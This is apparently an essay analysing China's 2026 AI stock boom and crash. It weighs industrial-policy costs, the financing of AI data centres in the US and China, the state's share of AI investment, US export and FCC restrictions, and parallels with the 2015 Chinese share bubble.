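In *Industrial Policy in China*, International Monetary Fund economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries cost about 4% of GDP a year. They based this on the accounts of listed companies and the national land registry. Using an economic model, they also found that subsidies tended to cause excess production, while trade and regulatory barriers held production back. They estimate that, by sending labour and capital to less productive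 uses, these policies together lowered China's productivity (the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by about 1.2%.

The two figures measure different things, so adding them would be a mistake. Much of the 4% is money that moves from the government to companies, which may spend it on something useful. The 1.2% is output the economy loses because workers and capital are in the wrong places.

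Some of the waste comes from the copying seen in AI. In a column republished by the Zimbabwean newspaper NewsDay, the three economists pointed to local governments competing to subsidise the same national priorities. Fang, Li and Lu also found that companies were less productive in cities that copied others, according to SCCEI's summary.

These findings weaken Wang's argument if it is meant to show that the policy was worth the money, but they do not refute it. They cover all favoured industries, and AI could turn out better or worse than average. An estimate of misplaced labour and capital may also miss later benefits, such as what companies learn by competing. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI alone.

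### The campaign against price wars

The Politburo has launched a campaign against involution, and Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition. Wang lists pledges of self-discipline by industry groups, a few mergers arranged by the state, and draft amendments to the Pricing Law that would ban sales below cost. Wang finds no meaningful results so far.

AI prices in 2026 support that judgement. The largest cuts came after the campaign had begun, and developers announced them openly. Where prices rose, scarce computing power and better models are more likely reasons than the campaign. DeepSeek, for example, rations its computing power by charging more at busy hours, and Zhipu said its customers were using its models for longer and more valuable tasks.

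A ban on selling below cost would be hard to apply to AI, because regulators would have to decide which costs count. If they counted only the cost of running a model, Zhipu and MiniMax would already comply on average, since both have positive gross margins. If they also counted research spending, both companies would have to charge roughly three times as much.

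## How AI investment is decided and paid for in the United States and China

Blaming Beijing for the crash makes sense only if officials waste more on AI than companies would. American companies offer the best test of this, because they are spending far more than China on the same kinds of data centres and chips, and their government does not order them to.

In China, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance decide on and pay for AI investments much as American companies do, while local governments and state companies do so differently.

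| Question | American technology companies | Chinese technology companies | Chinese governments and state companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Executives and, at Meta, a controlling founder | Executives, but Beijing and Washington limit which chips they can buy | Central planners and city leaders |
| Whose money is it? | Profits, then money from bondholders, landlords and private lenders | Profits, then bank loans and new shares | Taxes, government bonds, state banks and city-owned companies |
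| What return do they want? | Profit, and interest for lenders | Profit; Alibaba expects to recover its costs in three years | Growth, capacity and tax revenue, and sometimes profit |
| Who bears a loss? | Shareholders, then lenders and landlords | Shareholders, then banks | Taxpayers, state banks and the next city leader |
| What stops a bad project? | Investors who sell, or lenders who refuse or charge more | The same, and a shortage of chips | Approval limits or an empty treasury |

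### How American companies pay

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are hyperscalers, companies that run very large computing networks. Together they spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

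For years these companies could pay for their data centres and have plenty of money left. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in minus capital expenditure, fell to $62.4 billion in the year to September from $209.1 billion a year before. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $33.5 billion more than its business brought in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, 第一财经 reported. Their combined shortfall that quarter was about $26 billion.

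A profitable company can still run short of cash. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion that quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, but it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. It more than covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. Alphabet pays for servers upfront but spreads their cost over six years in its accounts, so it has not yet deducted most of that cost from its profits.

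Bonds are the main source of outside money. Amazon sold about $99 billion of them in 2026, Alphabet $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Microsoft sold none. Bond sales by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta equal about 28% of what those three and Microsoft planned to spend, so the four companies still paid for most of it with money from their own businesses.

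Brill, who manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, is fairly relaxed about hyperscalers' debt. Since the end of 2024 they have added $365 billion of debt and $323 billion of yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. That measure makes companies whose biggest expense is data centres look more profitable, because it leaves out the cost of building them. Brill expects hyperscalers' free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029.

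Wider counts of the borrowing give larger totals. Cloud companies and data-centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 智通财经's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of debt related to advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such totals use different definitions, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). They also overlap, so adding them would count some bonds twice.

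Companies can also rent data centres that are mostly owned by outside investors. Meta holds 20% of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Its share comes to about $8 billion, and outside investors provide the other $33 billion, so Meta does not have to raise that money itself. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029, and the investors are relying on that rent.

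Some of this outside money is private credit, which investment funds lend directly instead of buying publicly traded bonds. Goldman Sachs counted nearly $200 billion of data-centre deals in private markets between early 2025 and July 2026, according to 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026).

Hyperscalers' commitments to buy or rent in future are larger than their debt. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt and off-balance-sheet contracts.

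### When suppliers fund their customers

In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The next month Nvidia's rival AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed AMD's chips and met other conditions.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, it has $3 billion less cash and a stake in the laboratory. The deal works if the laboratory later earns enough from its own customers. If the laboratory fails, the chipmaker has in effect given the chips away, even though it reported a large sale.

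These arrangements make demand harder to judge, because an order may depend on the supplier's own money. EconoTimes reports that, according to the Bank of England, circular financing and separate financing companies can hide who carries the risk. A large company may invest in a business, buy from it and sell to it.

### Public money in American AI

American taxpayers help pay for data centres that their government did not order, probably most of all through tax breaks. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of servers and other equipment from their taxable profits in the first year.

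At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a company that buys $100 billion of equipment and deducts the full amount that year saves $21 billion in tax. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $4.2 billion a year. The total is the same, so the immediate write-off works like an interest-free loan from the government.

At Alphabet, servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure. If the same share of the four companies' 2026 spending qualified for the write-off, their first-year tax would be about $80 billion lower than if they deducted the cost evenly over five years. The true saving is smaller because some of the equipment is abroad. The companies will also pay more tax in later years. The write-off doesn't depend on demand either, since a company can claim it for a server that is ready for use even if it has few customers.

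Chip factories get more direct support. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and created a 25% tax credit, which the 2025 law raised to 35%. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, paying with money it had already awarded the company. China's Big Fund also takes stakes in chip companies, on a larger scale.

Lee reports that Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted about $7.2 billion allocated to federal AI contracts up to March 2026. That equals about 1% of the four companies' planned spending for the year.

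Political backing can make a private project look public. OpenAI, SoftBank and other private investors were supposed to fund Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. But President Trump announced it at the White House, and Tech Wire Asia (2025) calls it a US government project.

American AI investment is therefore market-led but partly subsidized. American support differs from Chinese local support mainly in that most of it follows what companies decide to buy, while a Chinese city is more likely to choose the site, set a capacity target and have its own company buy the machines.

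### What Chinese technology companies spend

By the autumn of 2026, China's biggest technology companies were also spending more cash than they earned. Tencent's capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times the figure a year earlier, according to *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026). Its free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been plus 16.9 billion without about 86 billion yuan in advance payments for computing power.

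Tencent's executives expect cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027 and the company's finances to improve in 2028, according to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026). They are also counting on equipment prices to fall by then.

Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan on capital investment in the third quarter, 60% more than a year earlier, and its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan. In August it had raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares and promised to spend the money on AI. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects to recover the cost of AI computing within three years. If Alibaba's servers stayed useful for six years, the period Alphabet uses in its accounts, that would leave about three years of gains.

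ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the largest spender, and its spending is the hardest to check because the company is not publicly listed. In late May it was discussing capital expenditure of up to $70 billion for 2026, more than twice its 2025 total, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). It planned to pay for much of this from its 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports that its first-half profit fell by less than 10%.

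ByteDance first sought to borrow about $20 billion, but foreign banks offered so much that it raised the loan to $29.6 billion, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. Citigroup and JPMorgan arranged the loan, which runs for three years and can be extended to five. ByteDance pays 0.68 percentage points above a standard dollar interest rate, a smaller margin than on its previous foreign loan.

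This spending is privately funded, but two governments influence how the companies use the money. ByteDance gave Chinese AI chips a larger share of its budget partly because Beijing had called for it, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). New export controls on computing power then reduced the supply of advanced chips in China and in the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent them. In November Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for building capacity. Tencent said its next model might take longer.

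### How much comes from the state

Estimates of the state's share differ mainly because they include different things. In June 2025, according to Tech Wire Asia, Bank of America forecast total Chinese AI investment of $84–98 billion (about 600–700 billion yuan) for that year. It expected up to 400 billion yuan from government, 172 billion yuan from internet companies, and the rest from telecoms operators and special-purpose bonds.

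Researchers at Renmin University expected companies to invest 490 billion yuan in 2025, according to a summary in China Banking News. That figure includes investment by the three big state telecoms operators.

The credit-rating agency Moody's puts capital expenditure by leading technology companies at $65 billion for 2025, $140 billion for 2026 and $165 billion for 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

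| Estimate | Period | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 2024 | 24.7 billion yuan | State investment in computing centres found in procurement documents |
| Bank of America | 2025 | Up to 400 billion yuan | Government spending on AI |
| Bank of America | 2025 | 172 billion yuan | Internet companies |
| Renmin University | 2025 | 490 billion yuan | Technology companies and state telecoms operators |
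| Moody's | 2025 | $65 billion, about 465 billion yuan | Leading technology companies |
| Moody's | 2026 | $140 billion, about 940 billion yuan | Leading technology companies |

Moody's figure for private companies in 2025 is more than two and a half times Bank of America's $24 billion. Bank of America may have left out ByteDance, which would explain much of the gap. Bloomberg's report suggests that ByteDance spent less than $35 billion that year, and adding an amount close to that would bring the bank's figure nearly to Moody's total. The bank also made its forecast in mid-year and may have counted only spending on AI.

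The bank's government figure is more puzzling, because it is far larger than Reuters' count for the year before. It must include much more than computing centres, perhaps power supply, networks and chip funds. It also matches the 400 billion yuan a year that officials had expected national data infrastructure to attract from all sources. That may be a coincidence, but if the bank used the official number, some of the money it counted as government investment was private.

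Broader totals are even less useful for measuring AI spending. The central government's 2025 budget set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology, but that covers every field of research.

By Bank of America's figures, the Chinese government supplied between 57% and 67% of the country's AI investment in 2025. Counting telecoms operators and special-purpose bonds as state money raises the share to between 71% and 75%. Combining the bank's figure for government investment with Moody's figure for company investment, and leaving out the operators, lowers it to about 46%. Bank of America's forecast therefore reasonably supports the claim that the state pays for most of China's AI, but a different estimate of private companies' investment can reverse that conclusion.

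### Did the state's share fall in 2026?

The state's share of AI investment in China probably fell, because private spending roughly doubled. If government spending stayed at 400 billion yuan, Moody's figures imply that its share fell from about 46% to 30%. On Bank of America's wider definition, the share would fall to between 55% and 61% if the internet companies' spending doubled from 172 billion yuan and everything else stayed the same.

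How far the state's share falls depends heavily on ByteDance. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent about 328 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, excluding Baidu's third quarter. If they spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, their total for the year would be around $69 billion. Moody's total of $140 billion is therefore plausible only if ByteDance spends close to the full $70 billion it was discussing. If ByteDance spent no more than in 2025, the state's share would still fall below 40%.

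Government spending may have changed, but it would have had to double to keep its share at 46%. The 2 trillion yuan plan could eventually add about that much each year, but it was still at an early stage in June. The share could rise again in 2027 if export controls force private companies to buy less.

The state's influence on AI investment probably fell by less than its share of the funding. For example, ByteDance's purchases of Chinese chips count as private investment, although Beijing encouraged them. But the argument about the crash depends on where the money came from, and by 2026 much of the growth in Chinese AI spending came from companies risking their own profits. That growth was fastest just as the STAR 50 was falling.

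### Can the smaller spender overbuild?

American companies spend so much more on AI than Chinese companies that accusing China of overinvestment may seem odd. Moody's expects six American hyperscalers to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, roughly six times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Lee reports that Capital Group, an investment firm, estimates $791 billion for the American companies and $118 billion for the Chinese, a ratio of 6.7. The firm's ratio for 2025 was slightly higher, at about 7.5.

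Stanford University's AI Index gives a much wider gap, with private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. Stanford counts money that investors put into AI companies, so the total excludes Alibaba's and Tencent's spending on data centres. Such figures also depend heavily on a few American laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups.

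The gap in physical capacity is smaller than the gap in spending. American data centres had 52 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and Chinese ones had 28, according to the International Energy Agency. Building a data centre costs less in China, even before local subsidies. The capacity figures also include data centres built before the AI boom, while the 2026 budgets include large purchases of expensive chips.

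None of these ratios can show whether China has built too much, because that depends on how much capacity customers will pay for. If one country spends 600 billion on data centres and 10% of the capacity finds no customers, it wastes 60 billion. If another spends 100 billion and 40% stays idle, it wastes 40 billion, which is less money but four times the share of its spending.

The American companies were doing well by this test in late 2026. Revenue rose by 39% at Amazon's cloud business and 48% at Microsoft's. Google's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Part of that demand comes from AI laboratories that depend on investors' money, so it is less secure than it looks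 from the growth rates.

Large Chinese companies also have customers. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose by 64% in the third quarter, and its AI cloud business made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan. Its AI laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, partly because each answer the apps produce costs money. Businesses will pay to rent computing power, but Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) called the number of consumers paying for chatbots "immaterial".

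The half-empty local data centres do much worse, so the argument that China has overbuilt rests mainly on sites that governments encouraged or paid for. A shortage of chips limits the large private companies more than a shortage of customers does, although that could change once the capacity they have ordered is running.

### What makes each system stop

American shareholders can object to a spending plan by selling their shares. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results. Meta's fell 7%, and *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) links that drop to worries about the cost of data centres.

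By the end of October this pressure had not visibly slowed the spending. Meta had raised the lower end of its spending plan for the year, and Microsoft had trimmed its plan by $5 billion only because outside suppliers were late. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan". Meta's other shareholders can sell their shares but cannot overrule Mark Zuckerberg, and the company is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening his control.

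Lenders have more power over a company that needs their money. Oracle's long-term debt rose from $96 billion to $149 billion in its last financial year, and Standard & Poor's cut its credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Lenders then wanted a higher return on its bonds. Brill reports that investors in AI projects increasingly ask for finished buildings, faster repayment and stronger leases.

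In 2025, Beijing's planners began requiring new projects to have a contract with a buyer, much as a lender may require a signed lease to confirm that a building has a paying tenant. But a city official who wants a project has less reason to check the buyer closely than a lender has to check the tenant, because the lender loses money if the tenant turns out to be weak.

### How each system fails

The losses from China's local centres are spread across many cities, and city-owned companies can cover them for years by borrowing. Local debt gradually rises, leaving less money for other services. No single failure is large enough to force a national response, so neighbouring cities can keep building.

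American losses would be concentrated in a handful of companies and would appear much faster. If a company expects a data centre to earn less than its value in the accounts, it must record a writedown, which immediately reduces its reported profit. Even without writedowns, past purchases will reduce later profits. If Alphabet spent about $33 billion on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter, those purchases will add about $5.5 billion a year to its costs for six years.

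The sums are also much larger. If a tenth of the four companies' planned 2026 spending proved useless, they would lose about $73 billion, more than half of what Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend in total. The Federal Reserve compares the boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s and says losses could spread to pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks. Its *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* reports that market contacts surveyed by the New York Fed had already named debt-financed AI spending as a concern.

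The strongest American companies have large cash reserves to protect them. Meta still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities after its negative quarter. Moody's thinks large companies in both countries have enough cash to absorb 12 to 24 months of heavy spending without seriously damaging their credit. Oracle, data-centre developers and laboratories that rely on new investment are much less able to withstand setbacks.

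China's private technology companies could also fail the way American ones could. Alibaba does not expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028, and ByteDance must repay or extend its loan after three years. If AI revenue disappoints, the companies' shareholders and banks would lose money quickly, while cities would still be paying for idle centres.

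## Other causes of the boom and the fall

American spending on data centres also helped push up Chinese share prices. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink make optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back so that servers can exchange data over glass fibre. An AI data centre needs many of them to link thousands of chips into one system. Shares in both companies rose roughly fivefold in 2025. By late October 2026 they had fallen about 60% from their highs, more than the STAR 50. Their rise and fall are the hardest to attribute to Beijing.

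### Optical parts for American customers

Lee reports that Innolight's revenue from outside mainland China roughly tripled from a year earlier, to 39.62 billion yuan, in the first half of 2026. Its mainland revenue rose only 7.7%, to 2.16 billion yuan, so sales abroad accounted for more than 99% of its revenue growth. Even if Chinese governments and state companies had bought everything Innolight sold on the mainland, they would have accounted for only about 5% of its revenue.

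Capital expenditure by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu rose 18% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Innolight's interim report. Spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google rose about 86% in the second quarter.

Beijing may still have affected how much investors would pay for Innolight's profits, since its effort to bring households into the stock market covered every listed company. But Innolight's rise is evidence against the claim that an AI share needed state orders or subsidies to rise sharply.

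Both companies are listed in Shenzhen, so neither is in the STAR 50. The $480 billion therefore excludes their losses, and a cause of their fall is not necessarily a cause of the index's.

### A feared American ban

The US Defense Department acted first, updating its list of "Chinese military companies" on 8 June 2026. The list now has 188 entries, including Innolight, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). A ban on defence purchases from listed companies took effect on 30 June. Large American cloud companies also sell to the government, so the listing could make them wary of using listed suppliers even for their private business.

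30 June was also the day the STAR 50 peaked. That is probably a coincidence, because investors had known about the list for three weeks and had kept buying.

The larger threat came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic equipment before companies can sell it in the United States. Reuters reported on 4 August that the White House and the FCC were working on a ban on Chinese-made transceivers, according to Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*. Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* adds that officials wanted the ban in force before the end of the year.

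Innolight's shares fell by up to 16% in a day, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*. The sell-off in Chinese optical suppliers totaled $19.1 billion, according to Li (2026) in *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*.

The report clearly hurt the two companies' shares, but they had already peaked in June and July. Fear of a ban may have built up gradually, but the one day on which its effect is easy to see accounts for only about a fifth of the decline. It would take just over five falls of 16% in a row to bring a price from 100 down to 40.

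The FCC had still not imposed the ban on Chinese optical transceivers in the autumn. Its Covered List names equipment it considers a security risk, and new models of listed equipment cannot get authorisation. In July the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices to the list, but not transceivers. It finished another set of equipment rules in mid-September, which did not restrict transceivers either, according to *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026). On 10 November the FCC was still considering an import ban and Microsoft was lobbying against it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*.

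Investors had good reasons to doubt that a ban would last. The market researcher Cignal AI (2026) said it did not expect the measure to last, and pointed out that nobody knew what would count as "new" or "Chinese". It estimated that Innolight held 34% of the $7.7 billion world market for data-centre optical components in the first quarter, and that all Chinese suppliers together held about 60%. Counterpoint Research found that Western rivals such as Coherent and Lumentum could not replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's output within 12 to 24 months. TrendForce's analysis in I-Connect007 said that models the FCC had already authorised might also stay on sale.

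If fear of the ban had been the main cause, the September decision should have brought a strong and lasting recovery, but the shares were still down about 60% in late October. The threat of a ban remained, however, and the way Washington uses the FCC may help explain why. *Small Agency, Big Reach* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) relays a Chinese institute's argument that the White House finds the agency useful because its measures attract little attention. The FCC can restrict a whole category of foreign goods without naming China, then exempt some suppliers. An investor in Innolight could therefore neither rule out a ban nor estimate its cost.

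### When state backing becomes a risk abroad

Foreign restrictions are connected to the state-led explanation, though they are usually treated as an alternative to it. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the American government's reasons for each listing, and most of them concern ties to the Chinese state. CXMT, for example, is listed for its links with the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state companies. Several others are listed partly because they hold the title of "Little Giant", which Beijing gives to promising specialist companies. Official approval, which reassured a saver in Hainan, could therefore also help put a company on an American blacklist.

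Mainland buyers do not seem to have worried much about the Pentagon's 1260H list. The Pentagon added Unitree and CXMT to it in June, according to Trivium China's *Pentagon finally updates 1260H list* (2026), but CXMT's shares still soared on their first day of trading the next month.

Unitree is an even clearer case. On 28 July the FCC added foreign-produced advanced robots to its Covered List. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), the rule depends on where and how a robot is produced, regardless of the maker's nationality, so it affected Unitree whether or not Washington had singled the company out. Small investors still rushed into Unitree's listing less than a month later.

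The Pentagon's list carries no automatic sanctions, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*, and China's finance ministry responded to it with a notice covering 46 American companies. On 22 July, the FCC voted to bar devices containing key hardware from Chinese companies it considers security risks, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026).

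These measures could hurt exporters of robots and network equipment. They are a poor explanation for the fall in shares of Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX, which sell their AI chips mainly in China and have gained customers because of American export controls.

### Worldwide enthusiasm for AI

Investors across the world were buying AI shares, and China's boom may have been part of this wider trend. D'Silva's account begins in late 2022, when ChatGPT's launch alarmed American technology companies and set off their spending. Davidsen (2026), in *Herhjemme diskuterer vi AI-boblen*, an article in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, sees the same weakness in both places: AI has not yet earned back the enormous sums invested in it.

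American gains could raise Chinese share prices in two ways. Companies such as Innolight received American orders, and their profits rose. Others received no such orders but looked more valuable because their American counterparts had risen. A Chinese saver who saw that Nvidia was worth trillions of dollars could imagine that China's equivalent would be too, and capital controls made it hard to buy Nvidia instead.

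This explains much of the rise, including its timing, but not why Chinese shares became so much more expensive than American ones relative to profits. Some of that gap comes from young companies with very small profits, and the rest must come from something in China.

Worldwide investor sentiment about AI explains the fall even less well than the boom. The Nasdaq set a record about three weeks before 27 October, according to a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times. By then the STAR 50 had been falling, with interruptions, for three months. If investors everywhere had lost faith in AI, American shares should not have been reaching new highs.

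*China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* reports that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July set off a broad, sharp fall in chip shares. DeepSeek had done the same in January 2025, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. A good, cheap model can lead investors to expect less demand for chips. Kimi K3 may have added to the STAR 50's losses in its worst month, but American technology shares recovered and the Chinese index did not.

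South Korea and Taiwan would make a better comparison than the United States, because their companies also supply hardware to American data centres. Reuters reported that China's rally went higher than those elsewhere in Asia, but gave no separate figures for South Korea or Taiwan. South Korea also can't clearly show what happens without official encouragement, because its president, Lee Jae-myung, came to office in 2025 promising to lift the country's main share index to 5,000 points.

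CXMT and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix were all selling memory chips during a shortage, and all three reported enormous profit gains in the third quarter. CXMT still lost more than a quarter of its market value in the month to late October. Weak demand for memory chips cannot have caused the fall, although investors may already have been anticipating the end of the shortage.

### Savings with nowhere better to go

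Low interest rates gave Chinese households another reason to buy shares. In May 2025 the big state banks cut the rate on a one-year deposit to 0.95%. Property, the traditional alternative, was losing value. Individuals can convert only $50,000 worth of yuan into foreign currency each year, and may not use it to buy foreign shares.

In theory, low interest rates also raise the present value of distant profits, so a company expected to earn most of its money in the 2030s gains more than a bank that pays a steady dividend now.

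Low interest rates can explain why savers moved money out of deposits, but not why so much of it went to chipmakers. Savers could have bought many other shares. Those looking for income could have chosen banks, whose dividend yields were well above deposit rates, yet shares in the biggest companies fell while the STAR 50 rose sharply.

Low deposit rates also do not explain why prices started falling in July, since rates had been low throughout the rally. Savers had more choices than this explanation implies, as The Straits Times reports that many investors moved into defensive assets after their losses.

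### Tax, oil and bond yields

Several other suggested causes would affect the whole market, so it helps to know how much of the market's fall came from AI shares. Goldman Sachs' October estimate implies that AI companies made up 42 yuan of every 100 yuan of Chinese shares. If AI shares had fallen by 40%, those 42 yuan would have been worth 70 at the peak, a loss of 28. If the whole market had fallen by 20%, the 100 yuan would have been worth 125, a loss of 25. AI shares would then have lost more than the market as a whole, and other shares would have gained slightly.

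The fall in AI shares alone could therefore account for the entire decline. The calculation is rough, because Goldman's estimate includes Hong Kong, the 20% fall refers to 300 large mainland companies, and some AI shares fell by less than 40%. But if it is close, causes that should also have hurt liquor makers and power companies explain little of the decline.

Traders told Reuters that tax bills had contributed to the fall, but the article does not specify which taxes or who owed them. Investors who owed tax could have had to sell shares to pay it. Individuals in mainland China have long been exempt from income tax on gains from trading listed shares, so any tax they owed would more likely be on other income, such as gains on foreign shares.

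A higher tax bill would reduce companies' profits. Chinese high-technology companies can pay corporate tax at 15% instead of the standard 25%. A company that lost this lower rate would keep 75 yuan of every 100 yuan of pre-tax profit instead of 85, a drop of about 12%. If its price-to-earnings ratio stayed the same, its share price would fall by the same percentage. There is no sign that Beijing made such a change, and even one that severe would explain less than a third of the STAR 50's decline.

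*China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* reported Brent crude at over $111 a barrel and ten-year US Treasury yields near 5% in late October. China imports most of its oil, so high prices raise costs there and leave consumers with less to spend. Higher yields make investors less willing to wait for profits.

Higher yields reduce the present value of future profits. For an investor who wants a return of 7% a year, a profit of 100 yuan in ten years is worth about 51 yuan today. If the investor wants 8%, it is worth about 46 yuan, or 9% less. The required return would have to rise from 7% to more than 12% to cut the value by 40%.

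American investors faced the same yields, but the Nasdaq was down only 6%. Mainland savers should have felt the effect less, because they cannot easily move their money into US Treasuries. Oil and yields probably made the October fall worse, but they are unlikely to have caused the much larger fall in July.

### China's own export curbs

The first sentence of Reuters' analysis lists "curbs on Chinese exports" as one reason for the crash. In The Straits Times, those words link to an article about Beijing's plans to control exports of important AI technology. The traders mentioned later in the analysis blamed bans by foreign governments instead, so it is unclear how much weight Reuters meant to give China's own plans.

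Beijing could reduce a company's foreign sales by requiring a licence for them. This would hurt companies such as Innolight most, along with MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad. The accelerator companies would lose little because they export few of their chips. They might even gain if Beijing kept scarce Chinese hardware at home.

Export curbs would also be an act of the Chinese state. If they contributed to the fall, they would support the accusation that Beijing hurt AI companies by restricting them after encouraging them, but D'Silva makes a different accusation.

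### The bubble of 2015

China had a share bubble of similar size before the AI boom. The Shanghai Composite rose by about 150% in the year to 12 June 2015, when it closed at 5,166 points. That April, when the index was above 4,000, the Party's newspaper had told readers on its website that the bull market was only beginning. By 26 August, the index had fallen 43% from its June close.

China's 2015 stock bubble resembles the AI bubble in other ways. In March of that year Premier Li Keqiang announced "Internet Plus", a plan to spread internet technology through the economy, and the later AI Plus policy has a similar name. ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for young companies, more than doubled in the first five months of the year. By September it had lost over half its value. State-owned investors bought shares heavily in July, but prices fell again the next month.

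Official encouragement, a fashionable technology and millions of small investors were therefore enough to cause a crash of this size without AI. This supports the idea that Beijing's stock-market policy made a bubble more likely.

In 2015 almost every stock rose, while in the first half of 2026 the Shanghai Composite gained only about 3%. General official encouragement to buy shares cannot explain why investors were so selective. AI must have been the reason they chose some companies over others, whether because of foreign enthusiasm, actual profits or the state's industrial plans.

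Borrowing was also far more important in 2015. Loans from brokers exceeded 2 trillion yuan, other lenders added more, and the fall began as regulators were restricting these loans. Investors who could not repay had to sell, which pushed prices down and forced others to sell. In 2026 the exchanges tightened their borrowing rules in January, nearly six months before the peak, so that change probably did not trigger the fall.

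### How different groups of shares behaved

If state support had inflated prices, the companies that depended on it most should have risen and fallen furthest.

| Group | State money or orders | Foreign demand | Rise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers: Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX, CXMT | High: state shareholders at CXMT, a protected market for the others | Low for AI accelerators; CXMT gains from world memory prices | 400–700% on the first day for the three that listed in 2025 and 2026 | 37% to about half; CXMT about 15% from its first-day close |
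| Optical parts: Innolight, Eoptolink | Low: at most about 5% of Innolight's revenue | Very high: nearly 95% of Innolight's revenue | Roughly fivefold in 2025 | About 60% |
| Robots: Unitree | High: state funds among its shareholders, official targets for using robots | Uncertain after the American restrictions of July | More than sevenfold at the opening of trading | About half |
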